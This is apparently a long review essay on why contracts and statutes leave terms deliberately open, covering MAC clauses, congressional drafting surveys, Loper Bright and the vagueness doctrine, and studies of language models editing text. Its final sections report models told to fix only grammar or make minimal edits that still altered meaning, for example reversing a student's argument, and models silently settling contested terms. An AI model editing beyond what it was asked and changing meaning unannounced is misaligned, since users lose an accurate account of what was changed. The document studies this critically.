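Under a vague contract, the buyer may leave after a "material adverse change", and the seller can sue if it disagrees. A lawsuit costs each side $25 million and the court is right only 60 per cent of the time, so it is more expensive and less accurate than the earnings figure. Suppose the price is $100 million, the seller has spent nothing and the buyer leaves after the setback. If the seller sues, there is a 40 per cent chance that the court mistakenly forces the buyer to pay $100 million for a company worth $40 million to the seller. A 40 per cent chance of gaining $60 million is worth $24 million, which is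 less than the cost of suing, so the seller accepts $50 million instead. If it had spent the money and collected the full price, it would have had $60 million left. The seller therefore chooses to spend the money before any setback occurs.

The table shows, in millions of dollars, what the seller would receive at a price of $100 million and the result of each contract.

| Contract | Seller's return if it spends | Seller's return if it doesn't | Price the buyer will pay | Total value after spending |
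|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 60 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Precise | 60 | 62.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Vague | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 |

The precise contract fails because a seller with a bad case can profit, at no cost, when the figure gives the wrong result. Under the vague contract, the seller would have to pay for the chance of a wrong result, and that chance isn't worth the price.

A similar calculation applies when the seller is hiding something at signing. In a second example, a sound company is worth $100 million to the buyer and $70 million to the seller, while a company with accounting irregularities is worth $60 million to the buyer and $50 million to the seller. If the price is the buyer's only clue, the buyer must refuse four out of five offers to sell at $100 million to discourage sellers from passing off a troubled company as a sound one. With a clause based on a precise figure, refusing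 one in five is enough. With a MAC clause, the buyer can accept all of these offers, because a bluffing seller could expect only $20 million from a lawsuit that costs $25 million.

The first example is more fragile than it looks. The cost of suing discourages the careless seller by a margin of only $1 million, and it would discourage a careful seller too. If the seller had spent the money and the buyer falsely claimed a material adverse change, suing would be worth 0.6 × (100 − 80), or $12 million, well below the cost. The careful seller is safe only because the example assumes that the seller has all the bargaining power, so the buyer gains nothing by threatening to leave. On that assumption, a clause letting the buyer leave for any reason would have worked just as well.

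Choi and Triantis recognise that the benefit of vagueness depends on the ratio of litigation costs to the amount at stake, and suggest that parties adjust this ratio with termination fees, arbitration or limits on evidence. In a further example, where only the seller knows whether the setback has happened, sellers with good cases do sue, and legal fees use up some of the deal's value. Choi and Triantis aim to show that vagueness can be useful in this way, but they do not show that lawyers write MAC clauses for this reason.

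### Six questions for a drafter

Naveen Thomas, who directs a business law clinic at New York University, doubts that anybody could do such calculations for a real contract, because the parties would have to predict each possible dispute and its probability, date and cost. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, finds that none of the common drafting textbooks recommends trying. The theory also tends to treat the parties as a team minimising their joint costs, but each party usually wants the wording that favours it. For example, a service provider that plans to devote few resources to a project would rather promise "commercially reasonable efforts" than a list of tasks.

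Thomas proposes a decision tree instead. One party's lawyer asks these questions in order and normally stops at the first answer that settles the matter:

1. Would the vague term give my client a significant strategic advantage? If yes, choose vague.
2. Would the precise term reveal confidential information or send a bad signal? If yes, choose vague.
3. Would the precise term contain errors or omissions, or let the other side get round it? If yes, choose vague, and add precise examples if the remaining questions point to precision.
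4. Would the precise term cost significantly more to draft and negotiate? If no, choose precise.
5. Is the provision central to what the parties intend to do? If yes, choose precise.
6. Is a dispute relatively likely? If yes, choose precise. If no, choose vague.

One of Thomas's test cases is an executive's annual bonus. The vague version bases half of it on the executive's "individual contributions" and half on company results, measured against selected parts of the business plan, while the precise version uses a mathematical formula.

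An employer choosing between a vague standard and a formula for an executive's bonus first asks whether it would probably pay less under the vague standard. If so, it should prefer that standard and can stop there. If not, it considers what a formula would signal, since one based only on profit might suggest that the company cares about nothing else. If that isn't a concern, the employer considers whether a formula may leave out good work that is hard to measure, or reward an executive who meets the targets without deserving the bonus. A formula also takes longer to negotiate, but pay is central enough to the contract to justify the time. Because of the risk of rewarding the wrong work, the employer should still seek a vague standard with examples of what it will reward.

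The executive usually gains nothing from vagueness, unless the employer thinks she is unusually likely to sue. She may worry that haggling over targets will make her look unambitious. If she has no such worry and can meet the formula's targets, gaps in the formula can only help her, so she should seek one with no general standard attached. The tree gives each side's preferred wording, but the signed clause will depend on how they bargain.

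Thomas reports that the results match published guidance for lawyers. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since Thomas also chose the cases and answered the questions, and he accepts that nobody can measure whether the tree saves money. The tree is useful in practice because it shows what a drafter needs to know. An AI tool could probably tell from the employment contract alone that the bonus is central, but not whether the employer expects to pay less under a loose standard or whether the executive has a history of suing. The opening question also shows that some vague wording serves one party at the other's expense, which raises an ethical problem for anyone drafting for one side.

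### Gaps that nobody planned

Even one company may not have a single intention. Hwang interviewed two dozen people who negotiate deals inside companies, in industries from technology to hotels. They described a process like getting a bill through a legislature, in which each department had its own goals and could often block the deal, so the negotiators had to collect approvals and trade favours before they met the other side. Hwang argues that vague and incomplete terms can be by-products of this process. If the sales and legal departments want different things from a clause, both may approve only a vague phrase.

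The interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest a category between deliberate vagueness and drafting error. A phrase may be vague because several people each accepted it for their own reasons, without anyone deciding to make it vague. The question of whether the parties intended the vagueness may then have no clear answer. Replacing the phrase could still upset the compromise inside one of the companies, and the other company's lawyers would not know why.

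Parties may also leave gaps because they expect to cooperate later, or expect a court to insist on fair dealing. American contract law includes an implied duty of good faith, but courts and scholars disagree about how much it should add to a contract. In Market Street Associates v. Frey (1991), a lease let a tenant ask its landlord to finance improvements, and buy the property cheaply if those negotiations failed. The tenant asked for money without mentioning the purchase clause. The landlord, apparently unaware of the clause, did not respond, and the tenant tried to buy. Judge Richard Posner held that exploiting the landlord's mistake could breach the duty of good faith.

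For *The Dragon Who Wasn't There* (forthcoming 2027), Glenn West, Travis Laster and Mitu Gulati gave about forty lawyers who work on large deals a harsher version of these facts, in which the tenant planned the trap from the start. Barnhizer (2026), in *A Deal Lawyer, a Chancery Court Judge, and a Law Professor Walk*, reports that the lawyers all preferred a narrow duty, under which courts add only what the written terms need to work. They did not want judges to construct the bargain the parties would have made with perfect foresight.

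These were experienced lawyers with sophisticated clients, and small businesses might well want more protection. But their answers still bear on how a drafting tool should treat silence. Parties who write "reasonable" knowingly give a court something to decide, whereas lawyers like these expect the court to add very little when the contract is silent. If a tool fills that gap with "the parties shall cooperate in good faith to resolve any matter not covered", the clause may seem to preserve flexibility, but it gives one side a new argument.

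### The case for clear drafting

Ken Adams, who wrote *A Manual of Style for Contract Drafting*, has spent years criticising the standard language of business contracts. A contact of his gave a draft article on the subject to Anthropic's AI model Claude. In *Claude Invokes the Fallacy of “Tested” Contract Language!*, Adams reports Claude's objection that litigated language has a known meaning, while clearer new language gives up some of that certainty. He replies that parties litigate wording because it failed to express their intentions clearly, so it makes little sense to keep using it. He expects AI to reproduce the faults of ordinary contracts because developers train it on those contracts.

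One comment from Claude is slim evidence about how AI drafts. Adams also has a commercial interest in the alternative, because he heads a business developing contract templates. His argument about litigation is persuasive for most clauses. It is weaker for MAC clauses, where buyers and sellers have a reasonably good idea from the Delaware judgments of what the words require. A tool that rewrote the clause could lose that guidance, even if the new version were easier to read.

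Adams does not want every vague term removed. In *A New Taxonomy of Vagueness in Contracts*, a post on his website, he warns that "promptly" invites disputes that "no later than five days after" would avoid. But he also explains that drafters use vague terms when a precise standard would be unworkable because they cannot control the future or another person's conduct. In a passage of his manual that Thomas quotes, he accepts that vagueness may be expedient if precision would make negotiations longer or more contentious. Adams therefore distinguishes useful vagueness from unclear drafting, though the post about Claude does not make this distinction.

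Chivers and Curran (2024), in *Ambiguity is the last thing you need*, propose writing contracts in a programming language. They argue that code has a fixed syntax and that a computer can run it without a judge. They treat vagueness as a type of ambiguity and say that a clause that cannot be turned into code is too unclear to use. This would rule out "reasonable efforts" along with drafting mistakes. They concede that code allows little flexibility.

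To test the idea, they gave court judgments to GPT-4 and asked it to extract the disputed wording and convert it into code. One case, MonSolar IQ v. Woden Park, concerned a formula for raising rent with inflation. The formula multiplied the previous year's rent by all the inflation since 2013, so it counted earlier inflation again at every review. With steady inflation of 3 per cent, ten annual reviews would multiply the rent by about five, while prices would rise by about a third. The court treated this as a drafting error. GPT-4's code copied the error, so it would have run without problems but calculated the wrong rent.

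In another case, Rainy Sky v. Kookmin Bank, the parties disagreed about whether a bank's guarantee covered refunds if a shipbuilder became insolvent. GPT-4's code calculated a refund, and Chivers and Curran note that this matched the UK Supreme Court's decision. The match is unsurprising because the model had access to the judgment. The code adopted one reading, but a programmer writing it before the parties signed would have had to ask them which reading they wanted.

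That would have been a good question to ask, and it is the best argument for clarity. Neither side seems to have gained anything from leaving the insolvency point unclear, and settling it in advance would have been far cheaper than going to the Supreme Court. The same is probably true of a broadcasting licence that Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai describe, which granted rights for "free TV". That could mean only the channels anyone can receive with an aerial, or also the basic channels in a cable package. Economic theory favours precision here too, since one extra sentence would cost almost nothing. Clear wording is especially valuable for consumers, who rarely have lawyers to argue over a vague clause, and Chivers and Curran point out that the law sometimes requires it.

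AI may make precise drafting cheaper. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* considers this possibility, but expects that rules against practising law without a licence could slow it down. If drafting costs were the only reason for vagueness, cheaper drafting should make contracts more precise. Scott and Triantis predict that cheaper litigation would have the opposite effect and lead to more vague terms. Cheaper litigation could also undo the effect that Choi and Triantis describe. If the lawsuit in their main example cost $20 million instead of $25 million, the careless seller could expect to gain $4 million by suing, and the buyer could no longer ignore the threat. Even if an AI system can write a precise definition of an executive's "individual contributions" in seconds, the employer and the executive still have to agree to it.

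## Why legislatures leave terms for others to settle

Companies that leave a contract term open usually expect to settle it between themselves or in court, but a legislature leaves its open terms to people who did not negotiate the statute, such as officials, judges and sometimes a police officer deciding whether to make an arrest. The effect of an open term in a statute therefore depends on who has the power to settle it, which changed in the United States in 2024.

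### What congressional drafters say about ambiguity

Members of Congress leave most bill drafting to their staff. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) reports interviews conducted in 2011 and 2012 with 137 of these staff. Most were lawyers for congressional committees, working for Republicans and Democrats in almost equal numbers, and 28 came from the nonpartisan offices that help write bills. Each answered the same 171 questions aloud and could add comments.

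When asked what causes ambiguity in statutes, 99 per cent of respondents named the need for consensus, 93 per cent the complexity of the issue, 92 per cent lack of time, and 91 per cent a wish to leave decisions to agencies, the government bodies that write detailed regulations under a statute. Seventy-seven per cent said that drafters sometimes do not know the best answer. The percentages count respondents, nearly all of whom had met all of the main causes, so they do not show how often each cause operates.

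Unlike the other main reasons for leaving a term open, lack of time isn't a purpose. Suppose a drafter finishing a bill the night before a vote notices that "vehicle" may or may not cover electric scooters, and lets it stand. Nobody wanted the term open, so a clearer word would have been welcome. Now suppose two groups of legislators disagree about scooters and accept "vehicle" because each hopes to win the point later. An editor who settles the question could make the bill lose its majority. If the legislators instead wanted a transport agency to decide after studying accidents, the same edit would take that decision away from the agency. The bill would contain the same word in all three cases, though committee reports might help to tell them apart.

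Drafters leave some terms open without realizing it. Courts have had to decide what "student", "percentile" and "charge" mean in federal statutes, and Gluck and Bressman doubt that drafters could often predict which words would cause such disputes.

Almost all the staff said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps about the details of implementation (99 per cent) or within the agency's expertise (93 per cent), but only 28 per cent said this of major policy questions. Staff may exaggerate how often their own profession makes hard choices itself, and some admitted that Congress sometimes has to pass them on. Trust in the agency also mattered. One respondent recalled that drafters wrote a 2008 consumer safety law very specifically because they knew the agency had problems. Another said that drafters can be less precise where there is more consensus, so loose wording can come from agreement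 as well as deadlock.

Courts often presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute and that no word is redundant. The survey found that many drafters know these presumptions but ignore them, because different committees write different parts of a bill and repetition can satisfy a particular supporter. A tool that makes terms consistent and cuts duplicates would follow the courts' assumptions rather than the drafters' practice.

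### From Chevron to Loper Bright

The Clean Air Act requires a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that states could treat a whole plant as one source, so a factory could add a polluting boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists argued that each boiler was a source. In Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's interpretation.

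The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes the two-step test that courts took from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another.

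The Supreme Court later justified this by presuming that Congress wanted agencies to resolve the ambiguities it left. The survey suggests that the presumption was partly right. Of the congressional staff surveyed, 82 per cent knew Chevron by name and 58 per cent said it played a role in their drafting. "I'm hyperconscious of the extent to which we are giving them room," one said. But most did not mean to delegate a decision every time ambiguity remained, and many denied that Chevron was why they left terms open. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, a second article on the same interviews, Bressman and Gluck add that staff saw themselves as communicating mainly with agencies rather than courts.

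The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. He reasoned that an ambiguity is not a delegation, and that many or perhaps most ambiguities may be unintentional. He also wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning", which the court must find.

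Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, agreed that some gaps are accidents, caused by sloppy drafting or the limits of foresight. She said others are deliberate, because Congress wanted experts to decide or could not form a majority for either answer. In all these cases, she argued, Congress would usually prefer to have an expert agency resolve the ambiguity rather than a court. The two opinions differ more about who should resolve ambiguity than about where it comes from. The survey supports Kagan's point that delegation is a common motive, but it did not count ambiguities, so it cannot test Roberts's suggestion about most of them.

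One of Kagan's examples is a 1987 law in which Congress ordered a reduction in aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". The responsible agencies took this to mean that at least half the park should be free of aircraft noise for at least three-quarters of the day. Under Chevron, a court only had to ask whether that definition was reasonable, and a later administration could adopt another reasonable one. Under Loper Bright, a court looks for the best reading. The question may stay open if the court finds that Congress gave the agencies a choice. But if it finds that the phrase has one fixed meaning, the agencies must keep to it unless Congress amends the law or another ruling displaces it, so the first lawsuit may settle the question for later administrations too.

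### "Appropriate" and "reasonable" since 2024

Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) point to two paragraphs of Loper Bright that leave agencies more room than the rest of the opinion suggests. The best reading of a statute may be that it gives an agency discretion. Congress can do this by telling the agency to define a term, by letting it "fill up the details" of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

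Federal wage law directs the Secretary of Labor to define the terms of one of its exemptions. The exemption covers some workers who provide companionship to people unable to care for themselves, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". A tool producing a plainer version might cut the quoted phrase as boilerplate. The exemption would look much the same, but the courts, rather than the Secretary, would probably have the final word on who counts as a companion.

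Flexible words also have limits. Congress told the EPA to regulate certain power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency decided it could ignore cost. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was unreasonable because judging what is appropriate requires some attention to cost.

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that courts cited Loper Bright more than 400 times in its first six months. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) sorts 91 decisions from the first 14 months by how the court treated the disputed term.

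| How the court treated the term | Cases | Agency's reading won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron ruling still applied | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The term was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The term gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

An earlier study that Goodwin and Holm cite found that agencies had won about 77 per cent of cases under Chevron. Goodwin and Holm's own count, which comes from an advocacy group, the Center for Progressive Reform, shows how much depends on whether a judge decides that a term confers discretion. It does not mean that the word "appropriate" gives an agency a nine-in-ten chance of winning, because judges decide that question and the outcome in the same opinion, and a judge who finds the agency's rule sensible may be readier to see discretion.

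Courts disagree on what wording a legislature must use to let an agency settle a term's meaning. In Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland (2024), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rule that lets some immigrants avoid deportation if it would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". Mondaq's *6th Circ. Ruling Paves Path Out of Loper Bright Twilight Zone* reports that the court refused to defer to the immigration authorities because broad language, without words expressly leaving the judgement to the agency, was not enough. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposes implied delegation (the idea that a law can give an agency this power without saying so), endorses the court's view in *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?*. Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned implied delegation during a Supreme Court argument about sentencing guidelines in October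 2026, according to the foundation's *Discussion of Loper Bright in Stinson Deference Case Highlights Justices’ Skepticism* (2026).

If the Sixth Circuit's approach spreads, "reasonable fees" and "fees that the Secretary considers reasonable" will leave different people to decide what is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may respond to Loper Bright with more specific statutes or more express delegations. Either response would make it more important to keep phrases about an official's judgement, even when they seem redundant.

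### "Necessary and appropriate" in fisheries law

In the case that the Supreme Court decided together with Loper Bright, a court considered the same phrase before and after the change. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, which governs fishing in American waters, allows fishery plans to require observers on boats, but the observer provision does not specify who pays for them. Another provision allows any other measures that are "necessary and appropriate for the conservation and management of the fishery".

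In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service required some herring boats to pay for monitors on certain trips, which it estimated would cost $710 a day. Boat owners sued, and in 2021 Judge William Smith upheld the rule by deferring to the agency under Chevron. An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court then overruled Chevron and sent the case back, so Smith had to reconsider the rule without deference.

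In July 2025 Smith, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, upheld it again, reasoning as follows:

1. The Act plainly allows the agency to require observers, and businesses normally pay the cost of complying with regulations.
2. "Necessary and appropriate" gives the agency a large degree of discretion over other measures.
3. The rule stays within the limits of that discretion, which include ten national standards in the Act, and the agency gave adequate reasons for it.
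4. The Act penalises boat owners who fail to pay for observer services, which would make no sense if Congress had not expected owners to pay.

The owners argued that Congress had expressly provided for industry payments on foreign boats, so its silence about domestic boats meant the agency had no such power. They said the penalty applied only to the foreign scheme. Smith answered that the penalty is not limited to that scheme, and that their argument would leave the "necessary and appropriate" provision without effect.

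The owners lost both times, but the phrase "necessary and appropriate" mattered more the second time. In 2021 the agency needed only a reasonable interpretation of the Act. In 2025 the judge had to decide for himself whether Congress had given the agency the power, and he relied heavily on that phrase in finding that it had. Shortening it to "necessary" might have seemed harmless to an editor in 2021. Under the new approach, that cut would give the boat owners a much better argument, because a measure can be appropriate without being strictly necessary.

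The result may not last, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026) lists an appeal as pending. In January 2026, the Chamber filed a brief arguing that the agency lacks this power.

### When wording is too open

Criminal law has the clearest limit on open wording. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts strike down a criminal law for violating the Constitution's guarantee of due process if ordinary people cannot understand what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. A criminal law that is too vague may therefore have no effect, whereas an ambiguous regulatory statute usually survives because a court or agency can choose a reading.

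In Kolender v. Lawson (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to give the police "credible and reliable" identification. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson, who liked to walk at night, about fifteen times in two years. The Court ruled against the law because it left each officer to decide what identification was good enough. Leaving the term for officers to settle was a problem because they could arrest Lawson before any court had considered what it meant.

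The vagueness doctrine does not require numbers or exhaustive lists. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with previous convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to assess the risk in an imaginary typical version of each crime. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. Courts can also uphold a vague law by interpreting it narrowly. In Skilling v. United States (2010), the Supreme Court limited a fraud law about "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks.

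Drafters seem to leave less open in criminal statutes. In the congressional survey, 12 per cent of staff brought up criminal law without prompting when asked whether a statute's subject affects how much they leave to agencies. One contrasted it with health care, where they give agencies more discretion. A tool that suggests precise wording is therefore more likely to help with a new criminal offence than with a health statute, although open terms such as "reasonable" and "reckless" are common in criminal law too.

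Outside criminal law, the limits on leaving terms open are looser. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this requirement is easy to satisfy. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a regulator collects contributions "sufficient" to support telephone and internet services, with no numerical cap.

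Canada has a similar rule for crimes but a very different one for agencies. In R. v. Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society (1992), its Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on agreements that lessened competition "unduly", holding that a law is unconstitutionally vague only if it is too imprecise to guide legal debate. The U.S. Supreme Court had rejected a comparable challenge to American competition law in 1913.

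Canadian courts normally defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute, as American courts did until recently. Under Canada v. Vavilov (2019), a court asks whether the official's interpretation was reasonable, with exceptions that include constitutional questions and cases where the legislature has provided an appeal to a court. The case concerned Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. Canadian law denies citizenship by birth to children of a diplomat or "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". An official decided that this phrase included the spies. The Supreme Court held that the interpretation was unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong signs that the phrase covered only people with diplomatic privileges.

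Canadian courts defer to agencies only within limits, but an open term in a Canadian statute generally leaves an agency more room to interpret it than the same words would in the United States. A drafting tool that treats English-language statutes as interchangeable could misjudge how much room an open term leaves.

### Governments begin drafting with AI

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI in writing and revising its laws. Its vice-president, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said this would make the process "faster and more precise". He presented precision as an improvement, though he did not address deliberately open terms. Greater precision would not improve some of the wording discussed in this section.

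The best-documented American plan to draft regulations with AI is at the Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, railways and gas pipelines. ProPublica obtained records and interviewed six staff members about the plan, which uses Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration in December 2025, attended by more than 100 employees, a presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department aimed to have a rule ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to the meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

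An earlier proposal, reported by the Washington Post in July 2025, went further. A leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office set up under Elon Musk, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, partly by having it draft the documents for lawyers to edit. Four senior technology officials told ProPublica they knew of no plan to extend AI rule-writing beyond the transport department.

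The officials ProPublica quotes discuss speed, volume and errors, but not which terms a rule should leave open. That choice matters to the department because American courts still defer in some cases to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed but kept in 2019. If Gemini replaces "promptly" with "within 24 hours" in a safety rule, companies will know when to report a fault, but the department will usually need a new rulemaking to change the deadline. The December demonstration could not show staff how Gemini handles such a term. One staff member recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

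## What language models do to open wording when they draft and edit

An edit can settle an open clause and still look like routine tidying. Suppose two companies have negotiated this sentence in a contract for factory machines:

"The Supplier shall promptly report defects and breakdowns that affect safety, and shall correct any fault at its own expense."

A drafting tool with instructions to make the sentence clearer might make any of these changes.

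| Edit | New wording | Argument that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a standard with a number | "within 48 hours" instead of "promptly" | The Buyer's, that an urgent danger called for a report within the hour |
| Add a definition | "'Breakdown' means a complete stoppage" | The Buyer's, that a machine running at half speed has broken down |
| Move a modifier | "defects and safety-related breakdowns" | The Supplier's, that it need not report harmless defects such as scratched paint |
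| Make two terms uniform | "correct any defect" instead of "correct any fault" | The Buyer's, that the Supplier must also pay to fix breakdowns due to ordinary wear |

The parties might welcome some of these changes, and a good lawyer might propose them. But each one takes an argument away from one side, and some are hard to notice. For example, if the model defines a term on another page, a lawyer who compares the old and new versions of the sentence that uses it will see no difference.

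No published study seems to have given language models deliberately ambiguous clauses and checked which readings remain in the output. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as editing student essays, repairing computer code and looking for flaws in contracts.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling a contested term in a way that bypasses the arguments through which people would normally agree on a meaning. Choosing the right sense of "arms" in the Second Amendment does not count, because context leaves only one sensible answer. They do not object to every choice of interpretation, since a model often has to make one to be useful.

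In an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered that it can. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. "Landscaping" might mean changing how land looks or maintaining what grows on it, among other things. A judge would ordinarily compare these meanings and give reasons that a higher court could review, but a plain yes or no omits both the comparison and the reasons.

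Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute the problem to pressures at several stages:

- Training pushes models towards a single confident interpretation and penalises hedging.
- Organisations often deploy models as classifiers, which have to give each item one label. A contract tool that can mark a clause only "acceptable" or "needs revision" has no label for wording that the parties left open on purpose.
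- Chat interfaces encourage people to ask one question and accept one answer.
- Users leave details out of their instructions, and the model fills them in from patterns in its training data.

Missing details should cause less trouble in legal drafting than in image generation, the example Gur-Arieh and colleagues use. A picture of a woman in a kitchen has to show her at some age, but a contract can require "prompt" notice without setting a deadline. A model that writes "within 48 hours" instead is adding a detail the text could have left out.

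They also see some improvement because ChatGPT and Claude increasingly offer several phrasings when a user asks for a rewrite. This helps with open wording only if the versions differ in meaning and the user can see how. For example, if the original left the timing open and all three versions set a 48-hour deadline, the user can choose only between styles.

The most important risk for negotiated texts is "coalition fracture". People can sometimes cooperate under a shared phrase because they understand it differently. The slogan "we are the 99%" brought together people who were angry about debt, housing or wages, and diplomats write open clauses for a similar reason. If an AI system gives the phrase one definite meaning, its supporters may discover that they never agreed, and the cooperation can end. Negotiators who notice such an edit before signing can ask for the old wording back, but by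 then they have all seen one side's interpretation in the text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual. It does not measure how often models resolve ambiguity or give a case in which an AI edit broke up a negotiation. Its closest example is a 2020 argument that using machine learning in criminal justice forces policymakers to spell out objectives they had kept ambiguous. Human editors also resolve ambiguity, but their habits differ. The paper's best reason for treating models separately is scale, because a habit in one widely used model can affect a vast number of documents.

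### What models did to student essays

The most detailed evidence on editing comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). Part of the study uses 86 essays that university students wrote for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The students revised their drafts after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

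Each model revised the essays under five different instructions:

- improve the essay generally
- make only the necessary corrections
- fix the grammar without changing the content
- complete an unfinished essay
- expand on the existing ideas

The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that software computes from texts. Texts with similar content get similar numbers, so the distance between a draft and its revision roughly measures how much the content changed. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area that contained no human essays. The shifts were largest when the models had to complete or expand an essay, but they also appeared when the models were told to make minimal corrections or fix only the grammar.

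One student concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When Claude Haiku edited the grammar, it reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which no longer supports the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently". Dropping "perhaps" from a diplomatic statement could turn a possibility into a government's position.

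The grammar result is hard to interpret because the models in the main experiment also received the expert's comments. Some of these concerned claims and evidence, so a model told to fix only grammar also had advice to change the content. But the comments also seem to have limited some of the models' changes. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the comments helped keep the revised essays from becoming so alike, and emotional language shifted even more in general and minimal edits made without them.

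Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns. In an essay, this mainly makes the style less personal, but a pronoun in a contract can have two readings. For example, if the Buyer must notify the Supplier when "its insurer" objects, an edit that replaces "its" with a company's name decides whose insurer matters.

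The distance measure cannot detect that kind of loss because it does not count readings. Moving "safety" in the machine contract removes a reading but changes only a few words, so the distance would probably be small. A thorough rewrite could produce a large distance and still allow both readings. Checking whether people still disagree about the same cases after an edit would be more useful. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring ambiguity in a similar way.

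There are other reasons the results may not apply to treaties or contracts. An essay has one author with one opinion, who can usually say whether an edit is faithful, while a negotiated clause has at least two authors, who may want opposite things from it. The three models were also small, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar contrast in another type of argumentative writing. Models often scattered edits through a text and notably changed its meaning, while people made self-contained edits that preserved it. The researchers then trained a model with rewards for keeping each edited sentence close in meaning to the original and for making the whole argument more appropriate. This model edited more like a person than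 competing systems did, and users could accept or reject each suggestion separately. The result suggests that training can reduce changes in meaning, though a reward for similarity has the same weakness as a distance measure.

### When models make a text less definite

Models can also make writing less definite. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and gave the other 55 access to gpt-4o-mini, to use however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all to produce text, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

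The proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users of the language model than among people without it. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs.

The researchers conclude that these essays failed to convey what the users really thought. They may be right, but people chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion about money and happiness might have been more inclined to let it write the essay. The random assignment does not rule this out. Neutrality also differs from vagueness, since a writer can state precisely that the evidence is mixed. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that models always push text towards a definite position.

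Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, provide more direct evidence from contracts. They asked four small models to draft 22 types of clause for dealings with businesses, consumers and governments, and collected almost 9,000 results. One clause from Qwen 3.5 Flash provided only that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", without specifying which law applied or whether the parties should go to court or to arbitration. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite produced phrases such as "industry-standard security measures" without any detail.

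Nobody had negotiated these clauses, so their vagueness did not preserve a compromise, but a user who received the disputes clause might think it was deliberately flexible. An AI system can therefore cause trouble by adding an "appropriately" that neither company wanted, as well as by replacing a "promptly" that the two had negotiated.

### Newer models and the pull of normal wording

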